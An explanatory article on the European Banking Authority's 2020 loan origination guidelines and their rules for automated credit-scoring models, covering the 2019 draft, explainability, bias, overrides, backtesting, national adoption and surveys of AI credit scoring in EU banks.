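# The European Banking Authority's Loan Origination Guidelines and Automated Creditworthiness Models

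## Origins, legal force and the disputed 2019 draft

The Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring are supervisory standards for how lenders in the European Union grant and monitor loans. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common rules and guidance for banks and their supervisors, issued them in May 2020 under the reference EBA/GL/2020/06. Most of the text covers general lending practice, such as who may approve a loan, what a bank must know about a borrower, and how it values collateral such as buildings or ships. A few paragraphs, chiefly 53 to 55, cover automated models, which include scorecards, statistical models and machine-learning models whose output informs or determines a credit decision.

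The competent authorities, rather than the EBA, supervise banks day to day. These are the national supervisors and, for the largest banks in the euro area, the European Central Bank. The EBA's guidelines are meant to get these authorities to apply EU banking law in the same way.

### Creditworthiness and the scorecard

A creditworthiness assessment is the lender's judgement, before granting credit, of whether the borrower can repay. In an explanatory note on the guidelines, the EBA said that the assessment should keep borrowers from taking on debts they cannot afford alongside their other commitments, and that it helps lenders keep each loan, and their lending as a whole, within the risk they have decided to accept.

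Lenders often use a scorecard for much of this work on small loans. To build one, the lender fits a statistical model, typically a logistic regression, to past loans with known outcomes. The model relates facts about each borrower (income, time in a job, missed payments) to whether that borrower defaulted, and the lender converts the model's weights into points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 points mean odds of 30 to 1 that the borrower will repay, and that every additional 20 points doubles the odds. An applicant starts at 540, gains 35 points for a long spell in the same job and 25 for low existing debt, and loses 15 for a missed card payment. The total is 585, which corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1, or a probability of default of about 5.3%.

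The score is only an estimate, and the lender needs a further rule to turn it into a decision. The lender might accept everyone above 600, refuse everyone below 560 and send the rest, including this applicant, to a loan officer. Authorised staff may also depart from the model's output under set rules, which is called an override.

Newer methods replace the table of points with models that are much harder to read. *Credit Scoring Approaches Guidelines*, a World Bank handbook, covers random forests, gradient boosting and deep neural networks as well as simpler techniques. A gradient-boosting model may add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, so nobody can follow its calculation by reading down a page.

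Loan-decision models differ from the internal models some banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold against their loans. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank that has its supervisor's permission bases this calculation on its own estimates of default and loss. A flawed IRB model can leave the bank with too little capital to absorb its losses, while a flawed loan-decision model leads it to lend to the wrong people or turn away the right ones. The IRB approach requires permission under the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR), which is binding law, whereas paragraphs 53 to 55 of the guidelines require no prior permission.

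Creditworthiness models and capital models differ in their use, not in their mathematics. The online risk management reference *Open Risk Manual*, in its entry *Creditworthiness Assessment Model*, covers any credit risk model that an organisation uses to assess a single transaction or borrower, and such a model may also supply ratings for capital purposes. Concerns about the two kinds of model overlap as well. In its *Discussion paper on machine learning for IRB models* (2021), the EBA warned of "black box" models and wrote that people need to understand a capital model in proportion to their involvement and legal responsibility for it.

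### From bad loans to lending standards

The guidelines began as a response to bad debt, not to artificial intelligence. Non-performing loans, on which borrowers have stopped paying as agreed, had reached EUR 1.2 trillion in June 2015, according to the EBA note. Such loans tie up a bank's staff and money, leaving it less able to lend. In July 2017 the Council of the European Union adopted an action plan on the problem and invited the EBA to issue detailed guidelines on how banks grant and monitor loans and oversee that work.

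The EBA had already written guidelines on how banks should manage and disclose bad loans. The new guidelines were meant to improve the quality of loans when banks granted them. In its invitation, the Council named "transparency and borrower affordability assessment" as possible subjects but did not mention models. The EBA added them, citing the growing use of automated models and new technology in lending.

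In its press release of 28 May 2020, the EBA (2020) described the loan origination guidelines as its first to combine prudential rules, which protect the bank and the financial system, with consumer protection. The guidelines replaced narrower 2015 guidelines on creditworthiness in mortgage lending.

### Legal force and dates

The EBA issues guidelines under Article 16 of its founding regulation, Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010. They are not legislation, but competent authorities and financial institutions "must make every effort to comply", according to the full text, which Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF (2022), attached to one of its own circulars. Under an arrangement lawyers call "comply or explain", each authority must tell the EBA whether it complies or intends to comply and, if not, why not. The EBA publishes the answers and treats a failure to reply as non-compliance. The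 guidelines affect a bank mainly through its supervisor, once that supervisor has adopted them into its own practice.

The guidelines spell out duties set by binding law, including those on governance and credit risk in the Capital Requirements Directive and those on assessing consumers in the Mortgage Credit Directive and the 2008 Consumer Credit Directive. Some respondents to the consultation complained that the EBA was going beyond those directives and anticipating their reform. In its published table of comments and replies, the EBA (2020) maintained that the guidelines were fully in line with the legislation, but conceded that they cannot override a directive or national law. They also cannot cover consumer loans below EUR 200, the minimum at which the 2008 directive applied.

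The EBA originally planned to apply the guidelines from 30 June 2020. Banks objected that they would have to rebuild computer systems and retrain staff during other reforms, and the EBA moved the date to 30 June 2021. It also gave lenders longer to deal with older loans, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The governance rules of Section 4, which include the paragraphs on models, had no such extension and applied in full from 30 June 2021. Finans Norge's *EBF, ESBG, EACB and EAPB concerns on the EBA Guidelines* records that four European banking associations still questioned whether many of the requirements were feasible during the pandemic. The EBA's *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* page lists the text as in force.

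### Whom each part binds

The guidelines do not bind every lender to the same extent. "Banks" in the table below stands for "institutions" as the CRR defines them.

| Part | Subject | Lenders bound | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4 | Governance, including automated models | Banks | 30 June 2021 |
| Section 5 | Loan origination | Banks; non-bank consumer and mortgage lenders, except for paragraph 93 | Loans granted after 30 June 2021; older loans if renegotiated after 30 June 2022 |
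| Section 6 | Pricing | Banks; authorities may extend it to those non-bank lenders | Loans granted after 30 June 2021 |
| Section 7 | Valuation of collateral | Banks; authorities may extend it to those non-bank lenders | Valuations after 30 June 2021 |
| Section 8 | Monitoring | Banks | Credit granted after 30 June 2021; data gaps on older credit to close by 30 June 2024 |

A non-bank lender that scores consumers by computer therefore falls under Section 5 but not under paragraphs 53 to 55. The EBA invited authorities to extend Sections 6 and 7 to such lenders, but not Section 4. The headings of Section 5 cover information, types of borrower and the loan agreement, and none concerns models.

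One requirement does apply to the models of non-bank lenders. The EBA wrote, in answer to a question about the minimum information on a borrower's ability to repay, that "institutions and creditors" must account for this information "in whatever models or approaches they use". This requirement covers what goes into a non-bank lender's scorecard, but it does not impose the duties in paragraph 54 to backtest the model (compare its past predictions with what happened), guard against bias or provide for overrides.

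ESBG, the association of European savings and retail banks, warned during the consultation that the draft could push lending towards unregulated firms and erode the business of small regional banks. Other respondents asked the EBA to apply the same requirements to all lenders. The EBA replied that its mandate covered only those non-bank lenders subject to the two consumer directives, and only for Section 5. The unequal treatment that the banks complained of therefore remained for automated models.

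### The draft of June 2019

The EBA opened its consultation on 19 June 2019 and took comments until 30 September. The EBA's *Draft Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2019) had a single paragraph on new technology, number 47. A bank using "technology-enabled innovation" to grant credit was to:

- (a) capture the risks of the technology in its risk management and controls;
- (b) manage the potential for bias, for instance from reliance on certain kinds of data, and protect its data and systems against corruption;
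- (c) understand the model behind the technology, be in a position to explain its results, and make sure that it was traceable, auditable, robust and resilient;
- (d) verify and monitor the outputs and compare their performance with that of "traditional methods/tools";
- (e) document the processes and models and review them periodically;
- (f) ensure that the management body, meaning the board in its executive and supervisory roles, understood how the bank used the technology and how it affected the granting of credit;
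- (g) ensure that the credit risk management function understood the technology's behaviour and could explain it.

PayTechLaw, a legal blog on payments and financial technology, discussed the paragraph under the heading "Technology as a risk", which fairly describes the paragraph's tone. But the draft still allowed automated decisions. Under paragraph 35(g), banks were to set the conditions for them, including the products, customer segments and limits for which they were allowed. That provision remained in the final text almost word for word.

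The EBA asked respondents whether the technology rules were "future proof". Several thought that they were not even clear for the present.

The 2019 draft did not define "technology-enabled innovation". Respondents asked whether the term covered all models, data sources and algorithms, and noted that every credit process now involves technology. The EBA declined to add a definition. It said the guidelines follow the definition of fintech used by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. That definition covers innovation that could result in new business models, applications, processes or products with a material effect on financial services. The EBA added that the section on technology-enabled innovation covers the same subject matter as its January 2020 report on big data and advanced analytics.

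This only partly settles the question. A neural network that reads bank-account data is clearly included, and a scorecard that a bank has used for twenty years probably is not, but a modest upgrade of that scorecard could be included or not. The question matters less under the final text, because paragraph 54 covers automated models whether or not they are new.

One respondent called paragraph 47(c), the rule on explanation, too prescriptive and argued that it would rule out the use of AI. The respondent said it should have focused on "sufficient interpretability". Others feared that supervisors in different countries would interpret the duty to explain differently.

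The EBA replied that the explanation needed depends on how directly the model affects customers and the bank's critical functions. It then gave "explainable" two senses. A model is explainable if a person can understand how it reaches a result. The EBA calls such a model interpretable, and it has to be fairly simple. A model is also explainable if a person can learn the grounds for a result, even when the model's inner workings are too complex to follow.

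The scorecard above is interpretable because anyone can redo the sum and see that the applicant lost 15 points for the missed payment. A bank would need a separate technique to identify the main factors behind a gradient-boosting model's result. The EBA's example was feature importance analysis, which ranks the input variables by how much each contributes to the result. The objection is much weaker on this wider reading, because a bank can produce such a ranking even for very complex models.

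A ranking calculated across all applicants may show that income matters most to the model without showing why the bank refused one applicant with a good income. Other techniques explain individual results. The World Bank handbook lists one, local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which fits a simple model around a single result. The EBA did not specify which kind of explanation it expected.

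The table records "No action taken" on this point, but paragraph 53 of the final text omits the duty to "be able to explain the outcome". Under that paragraph, banks should instead consider an interpretable model where the model's use requires explanations. The final text therefore uses the stricter term, "interpretable", and the more permissive sense appears only in the EBA's reply.

The most practical complaint was about paragraph 47(d) and whether it required banks to run two systems. Some respondents asked whether a broad benchmark would be enough, such as comparing Gini coefficients, which measure how well a model separates borrowers who default from those who repay. They also asked whether a bank would have to build a standard model as well and, if so, how long it would have to keep it running. Others said the term "traditional methods" was unclear. They argued that maintaining two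 methods would raise costs, cancel much of the benefit of the new one and put banks at a disadvantage against fintech competitors. They accepted a comparison while a bank was introducing a new model, but not as a permanent duty.

The EBA conceded this point, removing the comparison with traditional models and referring instead to monitoring and backtesting. The concession seems right, because backtesting compares a model's predictions with what borrowers actually did, whereas an old scorecard may itself be inaccurate. However, a bank that drops the older system loses a possible early warning, since defaults take months or years to appear and comparison with a second model can reveal problems sooner.

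The most widespread complaint concerned proportionality, and much of it was aimed at Section 5. The draft put all borrowers who were not consumers into one class, from sole traders to multinationals. Respondents argued that its lists of documents and ratios assumed a manual process, and that the required check on the "plausibility" of information assumed a human reader. Lenders offering small sums online or at a shop till do not process applications manually. AFME's *EBA consultation on draft guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, the response of a trade body for Europe's wholesale financial markets, likewise asked for requirements proportionate to credit risk, so that lending to private customers and small firms would stay efficient.

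The EBA revised the draft substantially in response. It separated micro and small enterprises from larger ones, took the prescribed ratios out of the main text and limited extra checks on information to cases where the lender has concerns about its accuracy. It also expressly accepted automated models, such as scorecards and behavioural models, for small loans to consumers and to small and medium-sized enterprises, provided that the models meet prudential governance standards. It did not create the separate, lighter section that one respondent wanted for firms with alternative methods of assessment, or set a numerical threshold for "small" loans. Paragraph 41 of the final text leaves banks to use models in a way that suits the size, nature and complexity of the loan and the type of borrower.

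### Parallel testing and the weight of the EBA's replies

In answering the complaints about comparison, the EBA also said that a bank should first test how a new model works with the rest of its systems. The bank then runs this "challenger" model alongside the old system and compares the results, and it may put the new model into production "only after a parallel testing period". The EBA suggested that comparing the two even after that can help reveal worsening performance or unintended discrimination.

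Paragraphs 53 to 55 contain no duty of parallel testing, although this sentence reads like a rule. Article 16's duty to make every effort to comply applies to the guidelines, and the EBA lists its consultation feedback among the accompanying documents. A supervisor could therefore hardly cite the feedback table alone to find a bank in breach for skipping a parallel run. The sentence would also work poorly as a rule for all lenders, since a new lender has no old system to run alongside.

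The table is still useful evidence of what the EBA meant. A supervisor who asks how a bank made sure that a new model was robust and fit for purpose, as paragraph 53 requires, can reasonably expect either a parallel run or a good reason for not doing one. Banks also have reason to take the table seriously, because the fintech definition and the wider sense of "explainable" appear there and not in the guidelines. A bank that relies on the EBA's reply to defend a complex model with a feature ranking cannot easily dismiss the same document's statements on testing.

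## What the final text of May 2020 requires of automated models

The final guidelines cover models in two sections, Section 4.3.3 (paragraph 53) on technology-enabled innovation and Section 4.3.4 (paragraphs 54 and 55) on automated models. Other paragraphs of Section 4 affect what a model may decide and what the bank must record. The guidelines use "should" for all of these duties, in keeping with their status as less than legislation.

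### What a model may decide

Paragraph 41 of the EBA's *Orientamenti in materia di concessione e monitoraggio dei prestiti* (2020), the official Italian version of the guidelines, requires a bank's written policies to specify how it uses automated models to assess borrowers and decide on loans. The bank also needs governance arrangements for designing and using the models and for managing model risk, the risk of losses from relying on a faulty or misused model. On model risk, the paragraph refers banks to the EBA's guidelines on the supervisory review and evaluation process, the regular examination in which a supervisor judges a bank's risks and controls. Lending models are therefore a normal subject for that examination, even though a bank needs no permission to use them.

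Paragraphs 63 to 66 concern the power to approve loans. Each bank should have a documented framework that shows who may decide what. Under paragraph 65, the bank has to set out the powers and limits of every decision-maker and of "any" automated model that takes credit decisions. Those limits should reflect the bank's maximum exposures and the make-up of its loan book, including how concentrated it is in particular regions, industries or products. A bank might, for example, let a model approve loans of up to EUR 5,000 to existing customers and send all other applications to staff. The guidelines contain no such figures, so the bank chooses the amount and the type of customer.

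When a bank delegates decisions to staff, paragraph 66 requires it to make sure those staff have the training, skills and seniority for the powers they receive. The nearest equivalent for a model is the set of checks in paragraphs 53 to 55.

### When paragraphs 53 and 54 apply

Paragraph 53 applies when a bank uses technology-enabled innovation to grant credit, while paragraph 54 applies to automated models, whether new or old. An established scorecard therefore probably falls only under paragraphs 54 and 55, while a new machine-learning model probably falls under all three.

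The duties overlap a good deal. The table follows the English wording in the Open Risk Manual, taking paragraph 53 from *Technology-enabled innovation for credit granting* and paragraphs 54 and 55 from the entry on creditworthiness models.

| Subject | Paragraph 53: new technology | Paragraphs 54 and 55: automated models |
|---|---|---|
| Risk control | Cover the technology's risks in the bank's risk management and controls | No separate duty |
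| Understanding | The model's capabilities, assumptions and limitations; for the management body, the technology's use, limitations and effect on lending | The model's methodology, input data, assumptions, limitations and outputs |
| Fitness for purpose | Required; consider an interpretable model if use requires explanations | No separate duty |
| Data and bias | Understand data quality; detect and prevent bias; protect information and systems | Have policies and procedures for detecting and preventing bias and for data quality |
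| Traceability, auditability, robustness, resilience | Of the models | Of inputs and outputs |
| Performance | Monitor continuously; remedy problems in good time | Assess output quality regularly, including by backtesting |
| Overrides and escalation | No separate duty | Required |
| Documentation | No separate duty | Required |

Some of the differences look like accidents of drafting. It is hard to see why only new models should have to be fit for purpose, since a supervisor would presumably also object to an old scorecard that was not. It makes more sense to demand continuous monitoring of a new kind of model and only regular assessment of an established one, because a bank has less experience with the new kind and it may fail in unfamiliar ways.

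Under paragraph 53(a), the controls should also be proportionate to the bank's business model, its exposure to credit risk, the complexity of the methods and how much it uses the technology. A small bank that tries out a simple model on a few hundred loans can therefore do less than a large bank that uses a model for its whole consumer business. But the paragraph does not exempt small banks or small loans from the other duties.

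### Understanding a model

Both paragraphs require the bank to understand its models, but neither requires anyone to follow each calculation. The bank has to know what a model can do, what it assumes and where it is likely to fail. For example, a bank that trained a model on salaried borrowers during years of low unemployment may know that the model's predictions are doubtful for the self-employed or in a recession. Staff can know this without being able to trace one applicant's score through hundreds of decision trees.

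The management body needs only a "sufficient understanding" of how the bank uses the technology, what its limits are and how it affects lending. Directors do not have to understand the mathematics. Paragraph 53 places the duty to understand the models on the bank as a whole and omits the draft's separate duty on the credit risk management function. This gives the bank more freedom to organise the work but makes it less clear who should answer a supervisor's questions.

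In paragraph 53(d), a sentence on interpretable models replaced the draft's duty to explain outcomes. The sentence is weak because it applies only if explanations "are required during the models' use", and even then the bank only has to consider developing an interpretable model. A bank could build a scorecard, find that it predicts defaults less well than its machine-learning model, and keep the machine-learning model. Paragraph 55 does not list this comparison among the things to document, but a bank without a record of it would struggle to show that it had considered an interpretable model.

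The sentence also doesn't specify who must need the explanation. It could be a supervisor, the bank's own staff, or a customer who has asked why the bank refused a loan. Whether staff count matters because paragraph 54 requires banks to have a way of overriding a model. A loan officer who sees only a low score has little basis for deciding whether it is wrong, whereas one who sees that the score fell because of a missed payment can check whether the applicant really missed it. If staff do count, which the wording allows but does not require, explanations are necessary in use wherever the bank relies on staff to correct the model, and the condition in paragraph 53(d) would be met quite often.

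The duties of traceability, auditability, robustness and resilience have no such condition. The guidelines do not define these four terms, but in ordinary usage a model is traceable if the bank can later establish which data and which version of the model produced a result, and auditable if someone outside the team that built it can check the work. It is robust if small changes in the data do not cause large changes in its results, and resilient if it keeps working, or recovers quickly, when part of the system fails. The EBA said in its reply to the consultation that it expects "all steps and choices made throughout the process" to be clear, transparent and traceable, so that people can oversee the model. This would include choices the developers made before the model scored anyone, such as which past loans to leave out of the training data.

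### Data quality and bias

A sound model can still produce bad results from bad data, so paragraph 53(e) requires the bank to understand the quality of the data going into the model. Paragraph 54(a) requires policies and procedures to ensure that quality. The bank must also protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information and systems, which in practice means keeping out intruders, preventing unauthorised changes and avoiding breakdowns.

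Paragraphs 60 to 62 add requirements for the data infrastructure, the systems in which a bank stores and links its loan records. These systems should keep information on the borrower, the loan and the collateral secure and intact from the day the bank grants the loan until the loan ends. They should be detailed enough to show the lending criteria the bank applied to each loan, produce a full audit trail, and record every departure from policy, including overrides of a credit score. Under paragraph 62, banks should consider using the data fields from the EBA's templates for selling non-performing loans. If a loan goes bad, the bank would then already hold the information a buyer wants, which fits the guidelines' origin in the bad-debt problem.

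The final text also requires the bank to detect and prevent bias, whereas the draft required it only to manage the potential for bias. But the guidelines do not define bias, and the word has at least two meanings in this field. Statisticians use it for a systematic error, as when a model consistently predicts too few defaults among the self-employed. In discussions of fairness, it usually means treating a group, such as women or people of a particular ethnic origin, worse without justification.

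These two kinds of bias can occur separately. A model may predict defaults accurately for two groups and still reject applicants from one of them far more often because that group has lower incomes. Its predictions have no systematic error, but their accuracy does not show whether the model's effect is fair. The EBA seems to have had both meanings in mind, since its reply to the consultation mentions unintentional discrimination as an example of a model deviating from expected behaviour. Paragraphs 53 to 55 do not list protected groups, name a measure of fairness or set a limit on differences between groups. A bank has to settle these points in its own policies, with the help of discrimination law, and paragraph 55(a) requires it to document its approach.

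### Overrides and human review

The guidelines place human oversight mainly within the bank's ordinary procedure for approving loans. Under paragraph 54(d), the bank should have control mechanisms, overrides and procedures for escalation (passing a case or problem to someone with more authority) "within the regular credit decision-making framework". These arrangements include expert judgement and critical analysis, as well as quantitative limits such as a maximum loan size for automated approval.

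A loan officer may override the model by approving an applicant it would refuse, perhaps because a missed payment turned out to be the bank's own mistake, or by refusing an applicant it would accept. Paragraph 38(h) treats overrides as exceptions to normal policy. The bank must set the conditions for approving them, the records staff must keep, and the criteria for referring them to a higher level of authority. It must also review overrides periodically. The guidelines set no maximum share of overrides. A high share could mean that the model is poor, or that staff under pressure to sell loans are ignoring a good one.

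No paragraph in Section 4 requires a person to review each decision, and several would make little sense if one did. Paragraph 38(g) has banks set the conditions for automated decisions, paragraph 65 provides for models with decision-making powers, and paragraph 55(b) concerns the effect of "these automated decisions" on the loan book. Paragraph 54(d) lists expert judgement among the tools a bank must have in place, but the bank does not have to use it on every application.

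Two further provisions on oversight come close to covering automated decisions. The Open Risk Manual's *Objectivity and impartiality in credit decision-making* reproduces paragraph 71, under which banks should ensure "effective oversight of the decisions taken by credit decision-makers". Paragraph 15 defines a credit decision-maker as a credit committee or a staff member with delegated powers, so this part of paragraph 71, read literally, does not cover a model's decisions. But paragraph 71 also requires controls that keep the whole decision-making process objective and impartial. The second provision, paragraph 78(m), deals with checking the quality of credit assessments. Its English wording, in the Open Risk Manual's *Credit Risk Management*, calls for "an appropriate sample size", so people may check only some of the assessments.

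The guidelines aim to give the bank control over its model. They do not give the individual applicant a right to a human decision, though data protection law may. The approach is defensible for small consumer loans, because an officer who had to confirm thousands of scores a week would probably approve most of them without much thought. Sampling and backtesting are more likely to reveal a systematic fault, but they do little for an applicant with unusual circumstances whose case is not in the sample.

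### A worked example

Suppose a bank uses a new machine-learning model to approve consumer loans of EUR 5,000 each (all numbers here are invented). The model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default within a year. The bank grants 10,000 loans, so it expects 300 defaults, but 420 borrowers default.

The bank first has to check whether chance could explain the 120 excess defaults. If each borrower defaults independently with a probability of 3%, the standard error of the number of defaults is the square root of 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 17. The excess is about seven standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

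However, borrowers do not default independently, because a recession or the closure of a large employer affects many of them at once. If the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults were just 0.001, the standard error would rise to about 57, and the excess would be only about two standard errors. The same result can therefore look like proof of a faulty model or like a moderately bad year, depending on the correlation the bank assumes. Paragraph 54(c) requires measures "appropriate to the model's use", including backtesting, but does not prescribe a statistical test.

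**Detection.** Paragraph 54(c) requires the bank to carry out this comparison regularly. Because the model is new technology, paragraph 53(f) also requires continuous monitoring. The bank should therefore not wait for the year to end if, for example, missed payments are well above the expected level in the fourth month. It also needs more than one measure, because the model may still rank borrowers correctly by risk while underestimating the risk of all of them. A Gini coefficient would not reveal that error, since it measures only the ranking.

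Paragraph 54(d) requires a procedure for escalating the problem, and paragraph 74 requires reports to reach the management body in time for it to act. The management body partly decides how bad the figures must be before that happens, because under paragraph 25(b) it sets the bank's appetite for credit risk, including limits and escalation thresholds. The actual default rate of 4.2% on these loans would exceed a threshold of 4%, but if the threshold were 5%, the result might stay with the modelling team.

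The bank then looks for the cause. Suppose that 2,000 of the borrowers applied through a price-comparison website, and that 180 of them defaulted where the model predicted 60. The other 8,000 borrowers produced 240 defaults, as predicted. The bank discovers that the website was sending income before tax, while the model treated the figure as income after tax. The model was working correctly but received wrong data, which is a failure of the data controls in paragraphs 53(e) and 54(a). The bank can discover this only if its records show how each loan originated and what information the bank used, which is the kind of detail that paragraph 61 requires.

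The bank also has to separate out any loans that staff approved against the model's advice, because defaults on those loans are not evidence that the model was too optimistic. Paragraph 61 also helps here, because it requires the bank to track overrides of the score.

Paragraph 53(f) requires "appropriate remediation measures" in "a timely manner". The obvious measure is for the bank to correct the income figures. Until then, it might stop automatic approvals for applicants from the website by changing the permitted customer segments under paragraph 38(g). It could also raise the score needed for approval, or retrain the model. Paragraphs 53 to 55 do not specify which of these measures to choose, set a deadline, or require the bank to switch off the model or notify its supervisor.

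Paragraph 54 contains no express duty to remedy faults. If the bank had been using an old scorecard, it would have had to backtest the scorecard and escalate the result, but the explicit instruction to fix the problem would not have applied. The difference probably has little effect in practice, because a bank that found such a fault and did nothing could hardly claim to be managing model risk, as paragraph 41 requires.

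Paragraph 55 requires the bank to document the model's method, assumptions and data, the approach to bias and data quality, how the bank uses the results, and how it monitors the effect of automated decisions on the quality of its loans. The account of the income error and the bank's response belongs in this documentation. Paragraph 94 also requires the bank to keep the information that led to each loan's approval, readily available to the competent authority, for at least as long as the loan agreement lasts.

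Paragraph 94 does not cover refused applications. Paragraph 38(i) requires a bank's policies to provide for records of the analysis and documents behind both approvals and refusals, but it sets no period for keeping them. Backtesting also cannot directly assess refusals, because the bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. If the website had reported incomes that were too low instead of too high, the model would have refused many good borrowers and the default rate might have looked excellent. Loans that staff granted but that the model would have refused offer some evidence of such mistakes. However, staff will have picked the more promising cases, so these loans are a poor guide to how the other applicants the model rejected would have performed.

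## Use by supervisors, banks and courts since 2021

### National adoption

In February 2022, the EBA's *Guidelines compliance table* (2022), which records authorities' "comply or explain" answers, listed 29 national authorities from the 27 member states. Fourteen complied, 13 intended to comply and two did not comply. The ECB complied for the large banks it supervises directly. The EBA last updated the table on 30 July 2025.

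By then, the guidelines had applied for almost eight months. After the application date, the table's rules treat an authority that still only "intends" to comply as non-compliant, unless it has begun the necessary legislation or has no lenders of the relevant kind. Some entries were probably out of date. Spain was among the 13, although Banco de España's *Supervision Report 2020* records that the central bank adopted the guidelines in July 2020.

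Neither refusal concerned automated models. France rejected only paragraphs 90 and 247, which cover keeping a single record of everything a customer holds and owes at the bank, because they conflicted with the French Monetary and Financial Code. Slovenia's market inspectorate, which supervises non-bank consumer lenders, said it had no power to adopt rules that bind them.

Ireland applied only some of the model rules to its credit unions. They count as "institutions" but fall outside the Capital Requirements Directive, so the central bank decided paragraph by paragraph what should apply to them, keeping paragraphs 54 and 55 and leaving out paragraph 53. An Irish credit union therefore has to backtest an automated model and provide for overrides, but the guidelines do not require it to make sure that a new model is fit for purpose or to fix the model's faults in good time.

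Portugal's entry best shows how supervisors apply the guidelines to banks in practice. Banco de Portugal added specific questions about them to its regular supervisory review and planned to issue recommendations to banks that fell short. Supervisors normally keep the results of such reviews confidential, so outsiders learn little about how strictly an authority applies paragraphs 53 to 55. An absence of public penalties would not show that banks can ignore those paragraphs.

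### Luxembourg and the non-bank borrower

Luxembourg told the EBA that it would comply by 30 June 2021. Its financial regulator, the CSSF, issued Circular 22/824 in December 2022 and applied it from 31 March 2023, 21 months after the EBA's date. The CSSF moved the start date for new loans to match but kept the EBA's deadline of 30 June 2024 for filling gaps in the data on older loans, so lenders had 15 months for that work instead of three years.

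At Luxembourg's largest banks, the CSSF supervises compliance only with the guidelines' consumer-protection provisions, including those on assessing consumers' creditworthiness, and the ECB supervises the rest. Both may therefore supervise the same scoring model, the ECB for its governance and the CSSF for its treatment of consumers.

In Luxembourg, non-bank lenders have to follow only Sections 5, 6 and 7 of the guidelines. The financial regulator, the CSSF, accepted the EBA's invitation to extend the rules on pricing and collateral to these lenders, but it did not extend Section 4, which contains the rules on models.

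When such a lender uses a model to decide on a loan of EUR 3,000, it still has to collect adequate information about the borrower and assess whether they can repay. But the circular does not require it to backtest the model, look for bias or let staff override the result. If the model treats income before tax as income after tax, as in the worked example above, the lender may well be failing to assess the borrower properly. Without a backtest to expose the mistake, the borrower may discover it only by falling behind on the loan.

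Spain protects some of these borrowers better. Banco de España applies the guidelines in full to specialised lending institutions, which lend without taking deposits from the public. It applies only the sections on granting, pricing and collateral to payment and electronic money institutions. A lender's country and type of licence can therefore determine whether anyone must backtest the model it uses to score borrowers.

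### AI credit scoring in banks

The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reported that 92% of EU banks used AI and the other 8% were testing or discussing it. Cometa's *FinTech and Traditional Banks* (2026) put the share at 88% for significant institutions, the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. Both figures cover any use of AI, not just lending, so a bank that uses AI only to summarise documents counts the same as one that uses it to approve loans.

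The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) implies a much lower figure for credit scoring. It summarises meetings with 13 banks between May and August 2025. Ten of them used AI for credit scoring, and the ECB noted that these ten were about 67% of the significant institutions reporting such systems in production, which puts the total at about 15. In the ECB newsletter article *AI's impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) counted 110 significant institutions in the 2024 data, so roughly one in seven had AI credit scoring in production. They also reported a strong increase in AI use, including for credit scoring, between 2023 and 2024.

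The count depends on what a bank calls AI. Singh and colleagues noted that it was unclear whether logistic regression, the usual basis of a scorecard, would count under the AI Act. Paragraphs 54 and 55 apply to automated scorecards whether or not they count as AI, so they cover many more banks than the estimate of 15 suggests. Better figures may come from the EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire (RAQ)* (2026), which asks banks separately about the AI techniques they use to assess creditworthiness.

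The banks in the workshops mainly used models based on decision trees for credit scoring. None used generative AI, which they considered slow and expensive to develop and not trustworthy enough. None let a model keep learning after deployment, which helps with traceability because the model that scored an applicant does not change by itself. Banks tended to keep their older tools alongside the new ones, at least at first. This resembles the parallel testing that the EBA described in its consultation replies but left out of the guidelines.

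The findings were less reassuring on explanation, human review and data. Most banks said they could explain in detail how their systems reached decisions, but some could name only the main risk drivers and not describe the full process. The ECB found no common understanding of what explainability meant, an ambiguity the EBA had left in its 2020 guidelines.

Human involvement also varied. Staff generally made credit decisions with the model's support, but banks often automated decisions on small retail loans. At some banks, the "human in the loop" only explained decisions to customers who asked. This is not the kind of control paragraph 54(d) is about unless that person can also escalate or change the result.

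Only a few banks reported that they applied data management standards effectively in practice and adapted them to AI models. This seems the most serious weakness, since paragraphs 53(e) and 54(a) both depend on data quality, and it is difficult for a bank to test for bias with unreliable records.

The banks reported all of this themselves. The ECB did not follow up with individual banks after the workshops or treat the results as a supervisory assessment, so the workshops could not have led to a finding that a bank had breached paragraphs 53 to 55. Singh and colleagues also warned against generalising from such a small sample.

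Cometa, speaking in a personal capacity, suggested that a stricter supervisor might ask whether the bank has considered if its model discriminates through proxies, variables such as location that stand in for a protected characteristic. The supervisor might also ask whether the bank can give a refused customer a meaningful reason, and whether people step in when the stakes are high. The question about reasons goes beyond the weak sentence on interpretable models in paragraph 53(d).

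### Testing the bias rule on real applications

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) offers a way to test what the duty to detect and prevent bias means in practice. The study used 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. It compared the accuracy of several models and their treatment of a disadvantaged group defined by ethnic and socioeconomic background.

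The main fairness measure was the disparate-impact ratio, the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of a comparison group. A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates. Accuracy is given as the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The last column of the table illustrates each ratio for a lender that approves 60% of the comparison group.

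| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio | Approval rate of disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 | 35% |
| After reweighing | 1.1 points lower than before | 0.85 | 51% |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 | 50% |

The logistic regression did not use sensitive attributes, yet its ratio was only 0.67, evidently because other variables carried much of the same information. The neural network was more accurate and had a wider gap, presumably because it was better at detecting such patterns.

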